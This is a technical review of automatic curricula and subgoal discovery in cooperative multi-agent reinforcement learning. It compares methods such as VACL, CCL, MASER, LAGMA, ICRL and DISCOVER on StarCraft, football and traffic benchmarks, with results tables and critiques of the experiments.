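The number of ways to divide agents into groups grows quickly, from 15 for four agents to 115,975 for ten. An automatic search has to consider these divisions, and for each group it must also choose a task and make the other decisions that a designer would make by hand.

Choosing good sub-tasks is hard even from a ready-made list. Ten candidate tasks can form 1,024 sets, or almost 9.9 million sequences if no task repeats. Narvekar and colleagues' definition of a curriculum allows even more options, since tasks can branch and join before the target.

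If the list is known to contain a good curriculum, an agent can practise every task instead of searching for the right order. *Sample Efficient Myopic Exploration Through Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Tasks* (2024) argues that if some curriculum through a set of *m* tasks needs *C* samples, training on all of them together needs at most about *m*² × *C*. The agent explores each task using policies learned on the others, so the combinations it tries include the useful sequence. With ten tasks, training without knowing the order takes at most about 100 times as many samples. This result is for a single agent, and it doesn't help if the right tasks are missing from the list.

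Judging each candidate sub-task also takes a lot of training, because how much it saves is known only after a team has trained on the sub-tasks and the target. *Rethinking Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning through the Cooperative Mechanics of Experience* (Diaz, Paull and Tacchetti, 2024) studies this problem for a single learner. It treats training tasks as players in a cooperative game, where the worth of a sequence is how well a learner performs after training on it. A task's value is the average improvement from adding it at the end of a sequence. Curricula based on these values were consistently optimal or close to it, but computing the values required training a learner on every possible sequence. Tasks can also interfere with each other, so a task that is useful in one set may be harmful in another.

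Suppose a team needs 200 million steps to learn a task from scratch and 90 million with the best curriculum, a saving of 110 million. Testing 20 candidates at 90 million steps each would take 1.8 billion steps, and the team would have to be trained 17 times with the best curriculum to recover them. With four runs per candidate, to allow for luck, it would have to be trained 66 times. If the team can't learn from scratch at all, even a long search may be worthwhile.

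Testing only the sub-tasks would take less computation, but Fosong and colleagues' experiments showed that good sub-teams don't necessarily make a good team. Another way to reduce computation is to share experience between candidate decompositions instead of training a new team for each one. In *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a single policy takes the chosen decomposition as an input, so an agent that learns to reach headquarters under one decomposition can use that skill under another. However, a decomposition tried late may look better than an earlier one only because the policy has had more training.

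## Choosing the order and difficulty of training tasks automatically

Training a new team on every candidate curriculum can take far more training than the best curriculum saves. An approach that needs less training is to pick each practice task during a single run, based on how the team is doing. The designer supplies a task space, a set of task variants described by parameters such as start positions, goals or the number of agents. An algorithm, often called the teacher, then selects which variants the team practises and when.

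### How VACL widens the set of tasks

Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning (VACL) applies this idea to teams that get almost no reward until they succeed. *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a task by its number of agents and a list of continuous parameters φ, such as the positions of agents and goals. All the agents share one policy π, whose success rate on task φ is V(φ, π).

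The aim is a high average success rate over all feasible tasks, with every task counting equally. Call this uniform distribution p. Most tasks drawn from p are too hard for an untrained team, so the team trains on tasks from another distribution, q, which VACL can change. Weighting each task by p/q gives the same average:

E_p[V] = E_q[(p/q) V] = E_q[V] + E_q[(p/q − 1) V].

Since V is never negative and x − 1 is never less than ln x,

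E_p[V] ≥ E_q[V] + E_q[V ln(p/q)].

The first term on the right is the team's success rate on the tasks it practises, which ordinary reinforcement learning raises by improving the policy. VACL alternates between this step and raising the second term by changing q.

Suppose the team practises ten of 100 tasks and always solves them. The first term is then 1 and the second is ln(10/100), or −2.3. If the team could solve ten more and practised all 20, the second term would rise to −1.6. It would reach zero if the team practised and solved all 100.

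This bound justifies widening the practice, but not starting with neighbouring tasks. A task that the team always fails contributes nothing to the second term, wherever it lies in the task space. The gradual widening depends on changing q in small steps and on a separate assumption that a policy does about equally well on tasks with nearly the same parameters. For these steps, Chen and colleagues adapt Stein variational gradient descent, which represents a distribution by a set of samples and moves them. Each practice task pushes its neighbours away with a force proportional to the team's success rate on it, so the set spreads outwards from the tasks that the team can already solve.

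The full calculation would be slow, so the working algorithm simplifies it:

1. It keeps a solved set of tasks with high success rates and an active set with moderate ones.
2. It trains the team with MAPPO on a batch that is 95 per cent active tasks and 5 per cent solved ones.
3. When an active task becomes solved, it creates new tasks nearby, by shifting the parameters away from other solved tasks and adding some random noise.
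4. It asks the simulator whether each new task is possible, discards those that are not (a landmark inside a wall, for example) and adds the rest to the active set.

VACL stops measuring the success rate on a task once the team has solved it. This saves computation but assumes that the team doesn't forget how to solve it.

A separate rule controls the number of agents. When the team does well enough with *k* agents, VACL starts mixing in tasks with more agents, usually 2*k*, and raises their share until they replace the smaller tasks. The hand-made team-size curricula instead switch to the larger team all at once. When Chen and colleagues tried a sudden switch, performance dropped sharply and the team ended up worse than with gradual mixing, especially in Push-Ball, where agents push balls onto landmarks.

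### What VACL achieved in 2021

In Simple-Spread, a team of agents must cover an equal number of landmarks. The team earns 4 points when every landmark is covered and loses 1 when agents collide. With 100 agents, VACL covered 98 per cent of the landmarks, using a single desktop computer. The best earlier result Chen and colleagues found was 89 per cent, from ATOC, which had more frequent rewards and let agents communicate. Coverage is a lenient measure, because a team that always leaves two landmarks uncovered scores 98 per cent without ever completing the task.

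Lock-and-Return is harder to explore. The agents must lock every box in a large room and then return to where they started. With two agents and two boxes, VACL succeeded 97.3 per cent of the time after 180 million steps. The best of four other methods reached 5.0 per cent and the rest stayed below 2 per cent. VACL then reached 97.0 per cent with four agents and four boxes, after 230 million steps in total. These are averages of only three runs, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap between VACL and the other methods.

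In ablations on Hard-Spread, where four agents must pass through narrow gaps between walls to reach their landmarks, VACL covered 97.2 per cent of the landmarks with the feasibility check and none without it. In the open space of Simple-Spread, the check made little difference (96.0 against 94.1 per cent). Shifting new tasks away from solved ones was also essential in Hard-Spread, where random noise alone failed. In Simple-Spread with four agents, noise alone worked about as well. Creating new tasks near active tasks instead of newly solved ones filled the active set with tasks that the team could not solve.

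The other methods also had the feasibility check, so it does not explain VACL's lead. Easy starting tasks might explain some of it, because two of them, GoalGAN and AMIGo, did not have such tasks in the main comparison. Chen and colleagues gave both methods easy starting tasks in small versions of Simple-Spread and Push-Ball, and VACL still did better. They did not repeat this comparison in Lock-and-Return, where the gap was widest.

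People still supplied a good deal of knowledge about each task:

- **The parameters.** Someone decided which positions could vary.
- **Easy starting tasks.** For four agents in Simple-Spread, everything began inside a square 0.6 units wide, compared with 6 units in the test.
- **The feasibility check.** The simulator had to be able to reject impossible tasks.
- **The direction of growth.** Someone decided that the team should grow, by how much, and in what order agents and objects should be added.

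When training in Lock-and-Return grew from two agents and two boxes to four of each, adding the agents first worked substantially better than adding the boxes first, presumably because extra agents make two boxes easier to handle.

Easy starting tasks can also give away part of the solution. In Ramp-Use, a single learning agent must use a ramp to climb into a walled room. VACL succeeded 99.7 per cent of the time, but its easy tasks began with the ramp already against the wall and the agent beside it.

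### Other ways to score a task

Many teacher algorithms prioritize tasks with a success rate near 50%, because a team learns little from tasks it always wins or always loses. One score used to find these tasks is learnability, which *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) defines as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate. Learnability is 0.25 when the team wins half the time, 0.09 when it wins nine times in ten, and zero when it always wins or always loses.

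*CCL* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also favours tasks with middling success rates, but creates new tasks by evolution. It keeps a population of tasks, trains the team on a sample, and estimates the value of the others from the most similar tasks in the sample. It then pairs up old tasks to make new ones. For each agent, it either shifts that agent's part of the task in the direction of the difference between the pair or leaves it unchanged. One agent's goal can therefore move further away while a teammate's stays close, which may help when agents learn at different speeds. The method also brings back some tasks from earlier generations to limit forgetting.

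In Lin and colleagues' experiments, CCL beat VACL on all five tasks, by about 4 to 9 percentage points. VACL did worse in these runs than in its original paper, which makes CCL's lead less certain.

| Task | CCL | VACL, as rerun by Lin and colleagues | VACL, as first published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp-Use | 98.4% | 94.7% | 99.7% |
| Lock-and-Return, two agents and two boxes | 99.1% | 95.4% | 97.3% |
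| Simple-Spread, four agents | 99% | 90% | 96.0% |
| Hard-Spread, four agents | 95% | 91% | 97.2% |

CCL does better than the original figures on two of these tasks and worse on the other two. Each study used three runs. In the ablations, changing the mutation size during training worked better than a fixed size or no mutation, and a curved score for task difficulty worked better than a linear one. However, the printed formula for the curved score is lowest at a success rate of 50 per cent (0.5, compared with 0.73 at 0 or 100 per cent), the reverse of what the text describes, so anyone reproducing the method has to work out which version the experiments used.

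A success rate gives a teacher little information about a task that the team has never solved, and it can also lead the teacher to choose the wrong team size. Zhao, Li and Pajarinen (2022), in *Learning Progress Driven Multi-Agent Curriculum*, point out that more agents can make a task easier. Their version of Simple-Spread has eight landmarks whatever the team size, and the team gets no reward until it covers at least four. A large team can do this by wandering, but a small one almost never does. A curriculum that went from few agents to many failed completely on this task, as did training from scratch with eight agents. VACL can safely start with few agents because it adds a landmark with each new agent.

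Zhao and colleagues first use self-paced reinforcement learning, an existing single-agent method, to choose the team size. While the average return is below a set threshold, the method samples team sizes with higher returns more often. Once the return is above the threshold, the method shifts towards the target size, pausing whenever the return falls back below the threshold. A limit on how much the distribution of team sizes can change in one update prevents sudden jumps.

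This worked, but Zhao and colleagues saw two problems with favouring high returns. With enough agents, even an untrained team succeeds, so there is nothing left to learn. A larger team also makes credit assignment harder. So they replaced the return in the first stage with the critic's loss, ½ E[(*R* − *V*)²], where *R* is the return that followed a state and *V* is the critic's prediction. A large loss suggests that the team's behaviour on that task is still changing.

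The three tests were Simple-Spread, a five-against-five StarCraft battle with a reward only at the end, and a game in which ten players must all choose different actions from a list of ten. Random play wins the last game about once in 2,756 attempts. MAPPO without a curriculum learned nothing useful in any of the tests, while both self-paced versions succeeded in all three. Using the critic's loss mainly made learning faster, and in StarCraft the two versions finished with about the same performance. In Simple-Spread, choosing team sizes at random also worked well, because the designers had set the range so that the average was about 11 agents. Knowing whether larger or smaller teams made the task easier therefore helped a lot, even without self-pacing.

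Like learnability, the critic's loss stays high for a task that the team wins half the time through luck, although more practice would not help. If a team wins with probability *p* and the return is 1 or 0, even a perfect critic has an expected squared error of *p*(1 − *p*) at the start of an episode.

*Towards Skilled Population Curriculum for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* chooses training tasks using the most direct signal, the team's return on the target task. Its teacher is a bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the reward that follows. For five-a-side football, the options are the full match and four simpler scenarios: a three-a-side game, a passing and shooting drill, three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper, and an empty goal. After the team trains on one of these, the teacher's reward is the team's return in the full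 match.

The best scenario changes as the team improves, so the teacher keeps separate preferences for different stages of learning. A neural network learns to imitate the team's behaviour, and its internal state summarises the current policy. The teacher groups similar summaries and learns a set of preferences for each group. Every scenario also keeps a minimum probability of being chosen, which helps prevent forgetting. In the training run plotted in the paper, the teacher chose the empty-goal and three-against-one scenarios less often once the team had mastered them.

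Over five runs, the team achieved a higher win rate and goal difference with this teacher than with scenarios drawn at random. The agents also had a two-level policy, in which the upper level picks a skill and the lower level carries it out. Removing either the teacher or the two-level policy reduced performance by about the same amount. In the full 11-a-side game, the trained team won about half its matches against the built-in opponent after 200 million steps.

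A teacher can use return on the target task to choose scenarios only if practice can change that return. If the team never scores in the full match, the teacher can't tell which scenarios help. The five-a-side experiments reduced this problem by adding rewards for moving the ball forward and for shooting.

### Language models as teachers

A language model can use general knowledge about what makes a task hard, which a numerical score lacks. In *cMALC-D* (Satheesh, Powell and Wei, 2025), the language model Qwen2.5-7B sets the traffic conditions for a team of traffic lights, such as the vehicles' maximum speed or the gap between them. It receives a list of recent conditions and the team's results under each, then proposes the next ones. If several proposals in a row are too similar, the method averages the next one with a randomly chosen earlier setting.

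Satheesh and colleagues trained the traffic lights with MAPPO on three road networks based on real data, running each method five times. They then tested the teams under new traffic conditions.

| Network | Average reward with cMALC-D | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Jinan, 1 × 3 junctions | 29.0 | 27.6 (replaying traffic settings with large prediction errors) |
| Hangzhou | 172.9 | 172.9 (choosing settings where the critic's estimate is rising) |
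| Jinan, 3 × 4 junctions | 116.6 | 115.8 (no curriculum) |

Only the first result shows a clear gain. The difference on the larger Jinan network is smaller than the standard deviation of either method, and in Hangzhou the alternative had a shorter average delay (140 versus 147). In the ablation, averaging new settings with earlier ones improved the reward by about two points on several tests in the small Jinan network, and made less difference in Hangzhou. On the larger Jinan network, performance often declined over time without averaging. No version used averaging without the language model, so it is unclear how much the model's proposals contributed.

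*MAESTRO* (Wu, 2025) similarly uses a language model to create traffic for 16 junctions in Hangzhou, but a fixed rule controls the difficulty. On a scale from 0.3 to 1, the rule raises difficulty by 0.05 after sustained good results and lowers it by 0.10 after a single bad stretch. Over four runs, the average returns were 157.0 for the basic version, 158.9 when the language model also helped to design rewards, and 160.2 for a version with looser instructions. All three versions used traffic created by a language model, so the comparison doesn't show whether such traffic was better than ordinary variation.

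Visual Inspection of Policies (VIP) gives the teacher a video of the team. *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) describes a StarCraft team with a 0 per cent win rate. The video showed the team gaining a clear advantage in numbers and then losing to a single remaining enemy. The win rate alone would not have revealed this progress. VIP kept the team training on the same battle, and the team's win rate rose to about 80 per cent.

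After each round of 10 million training steps, a small vision-language model, VideoLLaMa2-7B, receives one recorded battle, the win rate and a list of the tasks so far. It then names the next task, which consists of a map (the units on each side) and a difficulty level for the computer opponent. A second program matches the answer to the closest valid task. VIP does not know the target in advance. It builds a curriculum of 16 tasks from 12 maps, and the researchers then fine-tune the team for another 10 million steps on each test map. These are the average win rates on three maps that no curriculum had included:

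| Test map | VIP | Same model without video | Random tasks | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 marines against 11 | 53% | 51% | 49% | 40% |
| 3 stalkers against 4 zealots | 84% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots on each side | 76% | 21% | 59% | 16% |

The video made a large difference on the second and third maps, but VIP clearly beat random tasks only on the second. On the other two maps, the 95 per cent confidence intervals, based on five runs, overlap. The last column does not fairly measure what the curriculum saved, because the team trained from scratch had only 10 million steps, while the others had practised for another 160 million.

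Two replay methods that select tasks by numerical scores had win rates of only 0 to 4 per cent. This is weak evidence against numerical scores in general. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* cites earlier work showing that these two scores track learnability poorly, and Pantè and colleagues did not test learnability itself.

Tuning the learning algorithm was also a strong alternative. MAPPO trained from scratch with the best known settings for each map beat VIP on two of the three test maps and roughly matched it on the third. Finding those settings took about 17 billion steps per map, around 100 times as many as VIP's curriculum took. But the settings are now public, so someone who only wants to win on these maps can use them without repeating the search.

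Pantè and colleagues also found that StarCraft's difficulty levels, which suit human players, do not always put tasks in the right order for learning agents. Some maps are harder at level 5 than at level 7. This matters for methods that adjust the opponent's level during training. In *Overcoming Environmental Meta-Stationarity in MARL via Adaptive Curriculum and Counterfactual Group Advantage*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose one that raises or lowers the level according to trends in win rate and reward. It reached an average win rate of 40 per cent on StarCraft's hardest maps, although this result also depends on a new approach to credit assignment.

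### Why ordering tasks does not divide them

The value of a sub-task lies in what it does for the target task, and most of these scores do not measure that. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, break the value of practising a task next into three parts:

value = (importance of the task × progress on it) + (immediate progress on other tasks, weighted by their importance) + (effect on later learning).

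A teacher that looks only at recent progress on each task estimates only how much practice improves the task being practiced. Choosing the task with the most expected progress is optimal if all tasks matter equally and practice on one affects neither performance on the others nor later learning. A sub-task curriculum is almost the opposite case, because only the target task matters. Progress on any other task has no value in itself, so practicing a sub-task is useful only if it improves performance on the target or helps the agents learn the target later.

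Pappalardo and colleagues use a language model to estimate, before training, how much learning each task would help a single agent with the others. On 256 goals in the survival game Craftax, this led to substantial progress on some targets where choosing tasks by recent progress alone had led to little or none. The list of goals was still fixed in advance.

Even a perfect order does not change how the designer defined the tasks. In VACL's easiest version of Lock-and-Return, the boxes are close to the agents and the agents are close to their starting places. This shortens the journey, but every practice task still requires the whole team to lock all the boxes and return. VACL never separates locking from returning or assigns them to different agents.

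Whether a teacher can separate the stages depends on the parameters. In the crate example, if the parameters include whether the door is open, the teacher can start with the door open and close it in later tasks, so the team has to find only one joint action at a time. If the parameters cover only positions, the door is closed in every variant, and the team must always open it first, whatever order the teacher chooses.

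None of the methods above divides the task across agents. To reproduce Chainball's separate drills for pairs of agents, a task space would also have to include variants with some agents missing and with different rules for when an episode ends, and the training method would have to merge teams that had learned separately.

The football scenarios in Skilled Population Curriculum come closest to real sub-tasks, since shooting at an empty goal is a skill that a full match requires. But the researchers picked these scenarios by hand, and the teacher only decided how often to use each one. Similarly, a designer who lists the door among the parameters has already identified the sub-task.

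## Finding subgoals in the team's own experience

An algorithm can find subgoals by searching the team's past play for intermediate states worth reaching again. A teacher algorithm chooses among tasks that somebody has described in advance, whereas this approach doesn't require anyone to specify a subgoal, such as an open door, beforehand. Value-based methods such as QMIX already store past episodes in a replay buffer and train on them many times, so the search can use those episodes. It can't find a state that the team has never reached, but it may find a useful one that an agent reached by accident.

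### How MASER chooses a subgoal

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *MASER*, add this search to QMIX. After each new episode, MASER draws a random batch from the last 5,000 episodes. In each of them it finds, for every agent *i*, the time step that maximises

α × max *Q*ᵢ + (1 − α) × *Q*_tot / *N*.

Here max *Q*ᵢ is the agent's estimate of the return from its best action at that step, *Q*_tot is the mixing network's estimate for the joint action the team took, *N* is the number of agents, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The agent's observation at the chosen step becomes its subgoal for that episode.

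The following numbers are invented. A zealot, which fights at close range, and a stalker, which shoots from a distance, have played a four-step episode. α is 0.5, the value Jeon and colleagues used.

| Step | Zealot's own value | Stalker's own value | Team value ÷ *N* | Zealot's score | Stalker's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 | **5** | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | **5** |
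| 4 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 4.5 |

The zealot's subgoal is its observation at step 2, and the stalker's is its observation at step 3. With α = 1, only the agents' own values would count, and the stalker's subgoal would move to step 4, when the team's prospects were already getting worse. With α = 0, both agents' subgoals would come from step 3.

MASER then rewrites the rewards in the stored episode. At each step, each agent receives a share of the team's reward minus a small penalty for its distance from its subgoal. Agents with higher individual values receive larger shares.

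MASER trains a network to place two observations close together if the agent's Q-values for its actions are in similar proportions. The raw difference between observations would be a poor measure of distance, since two positions can be close together on the map but on opposite sides of a cliff. The target distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two lists of Q-values. If an agent with three actions has Q-values of 4, 1 and 1 now and 8, 2 and 2 at its subgoal, the distance is zero. If the values at the subgoal are 1, 4 and 1, it is 0.5. A short distance therefore means that the same actions look good in both situations, even if the agent couldn't get from one to the other in a few steps. An agent might avoid the penalty in an entirely different place where the same action looks best. Still, over six runs on a StarCraft map with a cliff between the teams, MASER learned the task with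 this distance and mostly failed without it.

The estimated value peaked at the subgoal, so the agent's later actions probably made things worse. Finally, therefore, MASER pushes the agent's action probabilities towards equality from the subgoal to the end of the episode, so that the agent will try something else next time. Removing this push lowered performance, and so did applying it from the start of the episode.

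MASER's policies never receive a subgoal as an input, so nobody can direct a trained agent to a particular one. The subgoals only change the rewards in stored episodes, so they don't give a smaller group of agents anything to practise separately.

### Four StarCraft maps

Jeon and colleagues tested MASER on four StarCraft maps: three marines a side, eight marines a side, two marines against one zealot, and two stalkers and three zealots a side (2s3z). With StarCraft's usual frequent rewards, most of the algorithms they tried did well on the first three maps. They then made the reward sparser, giving the team 200 points for winning, 10 for each enemy killed and −5 for each unit lost, but nothing for damage short of a kill.

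With 10 runs per method, MASER did clearly better than QMIX, COMA and three other methods, including ROMA, which learns roles. The exception was the battle with three marines on each side, which QMIX and the exploration method MAVEN could also learn. All the methods except MASER had difficulty in the eight-against-eight battle and the battle against a zealot.

This advantage might have come from giving agents any subgoal at all, so the researchers also tried using observations picked at random from the replay buffer as subgoals. These worked less well than subgoals picked by value. Using both the agent's own value and the team's value worked best, and the agent's own value seemed to matter more.

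The paper illustrates the choice with one episode on 2s3z. The zealots' subgoals came from step 4, when they stood in front of the more fragile stalkers, and the stalkers' subgoals came from step 11, when they were shooting from a distance while several zealots attacked a single enemy. A StarCraft player would consider both good positions. But the episode comes from just before the team had fully learned the task, when its value estimates were already good, so it does not show that the subgoals chosen early in training were sensible.

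### Subgoals that need a reward first

MASER estimates values from rewards the team has already received. Before the team receives any, the estimates reflect little more than the network's random starting weights, so the step with the highest value is arbitrary. The learned distance, which compares Q-values, has the same weakness, and so does the rule for sharing out the reward. An arbitrary choice might reinforce itself, because the penalty lowers the value of observations far from the subgoal and so makes similar subgoals more likely later.

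MASER avoids this circularity because the team earns points for kills. Untrained marines that shoot at random will sometimes kill an enemy, which raises the value of the positions that led to the kill. MASER can build on this long before the team wins a battle. In the laser tasks of Molinghen and Lenaerts, where the essential steps earn no reward, MASER did no better than VDN.

### Reusing whole paths and fragments

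A single observation contains no information about how to reach it. *LAGMA* (Na and Moon, 2024) rewards the team for following an entire path that led to a high return. The exact same state seldom recurs in StarCraft, so LAGMA first compresses each state into a short list of numbers and replaces that list with the nearest of 64 to 256 standard lists, called codes. Similar states then share a code, so a rare reward can raise the estimated value of all of them.

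For each code, LAGMA keeps the average return that followed recent visits, along with the best 10 to 30 sequences of codes that started there. During training it picks one of these sequences as a reference. When the team moves to a new code on the reference path, it gets a bonus of

γ × max(*C* − *V*, 0),

where *C* is the average return stored for the new code, *V* is the network's present estimate of the return from the new state, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose past visits to a code led to an average return of 8, but the network expects only 3. With γ = 0.99, the bonus is 4.95, which brings the training target up to what it would have been with the right estimate. The bonus disappears once the network's estimate catches up, so the team can't go on collecting it for its own sake.

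Na and Moon criticise MASER because its distance penalty may not match the training target of the team's value function. They prove that their bonus gives the correct training target if the reference path achieves the highest possible return. In the proof, *C* is the best achievable return from that state, but in practice it is an average that includes visits after which the team played badly.

LAGMA outperformed MASER and the other methods on the same four StarCraft maps with MASER's sparse reward. On SMACv2, a version of the benchmark that varies the starting positions and types of units, it did about as well as the other methods or better, but had no clear lead. Na and Moon think this is because LAGMA stores only the paths with the highest returns. If two good strategies diverge from the same code, LAGMA may discard the one with the lower return so far.

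An older method keeps fragments of episodes instead. In *Independent Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2019), each agent learns to imitate its own best past behaviour. The paper compares two episodes with these rewards:

- 0, +1, +3, +1, 0, 0, −20
- 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −15

Both episodes have a total reward of −15, so a method that ranks whole episodes would rank them equally. Yet the first begins with a stretch that earns +5, which may contain a useful skill. The algorithm therefore cuts random fragments out of every episode and keeps the fragments and whole episodes with the highest returns in a small "positive" buffer. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the buffer's contents from the agent's ordinary experience. The agent gets an extra reward for behaviour that the discriminator assigns to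 the positive buffer.

These are the win rates in two StarCraft battles, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Five marines a side | Two dragoons and three zealots a side |
|---|---|---|
| Independent actor-critic, no imitation | 45% | 23% |
| Imitating whole episodes only | 85% | 76% |
| Imitating fragments as well | 96% | 87% |

Most of the improvement comes from imitation itself, and the fragments add another 11 percentage points in both battles.

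Hao and colleagues also turned the climbing game into a chase, with payoffs that closely follow the original's, in which two rescuers must catch the same one of three animals. Their agents learned to catch the best animal, worth 11, while two standard methods, DDPG and MADDPG, settled on the one worth 5. A shared reward may explain why their agents did not settle for the lower payoff. If both agents happen to catch the best animal once, that episode goes to the top of both buffers, and they start imitating it at the same time. This works best when rewards are deterministic, and Hao and colleagues limited their study to that case.

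*MASTARS* (2026) applies MASER's idea to teams that learn only from recorded games. It keeps each agent's part of a recording up to the step with the highest estimated value, then generates a new continuation with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic data in small steps. The agents' continuations must be consistent with one another, which is difficult to achieve. In a task where three agents must each reach a different landmark, agents often collided when the model generated their paths separately. When it generated all the paths together, it mostly copied the recordings, including the mistake of sending two agents to the same landmark. Generating the paths one after another avoided collisions, but the landmarks drifted during the episode. MASTARS also generates one agent's path at a time, but repeatedly adjusts each new path to fit those already generated. The added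 data improved several learning methods on three benchmarks, including SMACv2. The method still takes its subgoals from estimated values, so it needs recordings in which the team earned some reward.

### Pursuing only the final goal

Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, question whether a team needs subgoals at all. Their method, independent contrastive reinforcement learning (ICRL), gives all the agents the same final goal in every episode. In StarCraft, the goal is to reduce the enemies' total health to zero. ICRL doesn't select intermediate goals or add an exploration bonus.

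The agents can still learn from battles they lose. If the enemies have 120 points of health left at some moment, ICRL treats the preceding play as an example of how to reach 120, a technique called hindsight relabelling. The critic has two networks. One converts an agent's observation and action into a list of numbers, and the other converts a goal into a similar list. Training brings the two lists closer together if the team reached that goal later in the episode, and moves them apart if the goal comes from an unrelated moment. Each agent then learns to choose actions whose list is close to that of the final goal, even if the team has never reached it.

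The researchers compared ICRL with MASER and LAGMA on 2s3z, giving a reward of 1 for a win and nothing otherwise. ICRL won about 60 per cent of battles by 5 million steps, while MASER's win rate peaked at 1 per cent and LAGMA's stayed at 0 per cent. Another table in the paper lists ICRL at 33 per cent after 5 million steps and 82 per cent after 8 million, so it is unclear how fast the method learns, but its lead is large either way. On four other maps, ICRL reached between 84 and 100 per cent. IPPO won nothing on any of these maps, and MAPPO won only on the smallest, where it reached 36 per cent.

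According to Nimonkar and colleagues, the agents had tried several strategies by 2 million steps, before winning a single battle. For instance, they first fled to the edge of the map and later learned to stand still and shoot. Some runs must have won battles earlier, because the paper's figures show an average win rate of 8 per cent after 1 million steps. Still, the agents plainly made progress with very few wins to learn from.

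ICRL's advantage was smaller in SMACv2. MAPPO finished with a higher average win rate than ICRL in battles with five units a side, but ICRL did better with ten. Nimonkar and colleagues suspect that random starting positions and unit types make agents explore more widely, which would help methods that learn only from the reward.

### Was the comparison fair?

Rewarding only wins is a reasonable test of methods meant for sparse rewards, but it removes the points for kills that MASER and LAGMA received in their own papers. Until the team wins once, neither method has any reward from which to estimate values. The result therefore confirms the circularity in MASER's design more than it shows that subgoals are useless. All of Nimonkar and colleagues' StarCraft experiments reward only wins, so they don't show which method would do better with points for kills. Nimonkar and colleagues also ran every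 algorithm without recurrent networks, which the published version of MASER uses to remember earlier observations.

ICRL also had information that the other methods lacked, because its goal was defined by hand as the enemies' total health. Relabelling let the critic learn from the first battle onwards which actions reduce that total, although no reward was explicitly tied to it. The usual StarCraft reward provides similar guidance because it includes points for damage.

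Nimonkar and colleagues addressed this objection by using the team's full observations as the goal. They took an arbitrary state from a recorded battle, set every enemy's health to zero and told the agents to reach it. ICRL did even better than before, so it does not depend on someone choosing the right quantity. But someone still had to construct an example of victory, which MASER and LAGMA were not given.

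Another experiment helps separate the value of this information from that of the learning method. The researchers gave four other relabelling methods the same goal and trained them on 2s3z for 8 million steps.

| Method | Win rate after 8 million steps |
|---|---|
| ICRL | 82% |
| Copying the actions that led to each goal | 38% |
| ICRL with a single network as its critic | 31% |
| A similar single-network critic that learns from its own later estimates | 16% |
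| Hindsight experience replay (HER) | 0% |

Three of the four won far more often than MASER or LAGMA, which suggests that knowing the goal and relabelling past play explain much of the gap. But HER, the original relabelling method, failed, so those two things are not always enough. The two-network critic also made a large difference. None of these comparisons added or removed subgoals while keeping the learning method the same, which would directly test whether a team needs them.

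ICRL also still uses intermediate goals in learning. Its critic learns how to reach every state the team happens to pass through, but the method does not give the agents those states as goals.

Another way to do without subgoals is to reward agents for reaching unfamiliar states, but an agent seeking such states can ruin its teammates' work. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) lets agents seek novelty only as long as the team's performance doesn't suffer. Each agent has an exploration budget, the amount of novelty it should achieve in an episode. Its policy update uses the smaller of the team's progress on the task and the agent's novelty in excess of the budget, so novelty can't make up for a joint action that sets the team back. The method outperformed strong alternatives on three groups of tasks. However,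 the budgets rise only after an episode's return exceeds a reference level, so they would stay at their initial values in a task where the team has never received any reward.

### When choosing intermediate goals helps

The best evidence for intermediate goals comes from a single agent. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *DISCOVER*, consider an agent that has one distant target and can set itself a different goal in each episode. The method chooses among states that the agent has already reached, and picks the goal *g* with the highest score. In the experiments, the score is in effect

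α × *V*(start, *g*) + (1 − α) × *V*(*g*, target) + σ(start, *g*).

*V* is a critic's estimate of how easily the agent can get from one state to another. It is negative, and lower when the agent needs more steps. The first term favours goals that the agent can reach, and the second favours goals from which it could reach the target. The method trains six critics, and σ measures their disagreement, which is greatest where the agent has little experience. The method adjusts the weight α so that the agent reaches about half the goals it sets. After reaching a goal, the agent acts at random for the rest of the episode and may discover something new.

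These critics also learn through relabelling, using states the agent actually reached, so they can evaluate a goal before the agent has ever reached the target. MASER's value estimates, by contrast, depend on the task's own rewards.

Over 10 runs per method, DISCOVER learned significantly faster than HER did when the target was HER's only goal. The tests included a four-legged robot in a maze and a robot arm moving a cube past obstacles. Methods that reward curiosity without setting goals failed even on the easier versions.

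It also mattered whether the goals led toward the target. In randomly generated mazes with more than three dimensions, strategies that chose goals only for being new and reachable consistently failed, while DISCOVER solved mazes with up to six. The number of places to explore grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but the agent only needs to learn about those on the way to the target. In the robot arm task, always pursuing the target worked better than some of the undirected strategies, so badly chosen intermediate goals can be worse than none.

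DISCOVER and ICRL have not been compared directly, though they seem to support opposite conclusions. Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared DISCOVER with HER, trained with an ordinary critic, and HER also failed in Nimonkar and colleagues' StarCraft test. Both papers therefore found that relabelling with a single fixed goal can be too weak. DISCOVER improved the choice of goals, while ICRL improved the critic. Training ICRL's critic with and without DISCOVER's choice of goals would show whether a team benefits from both.

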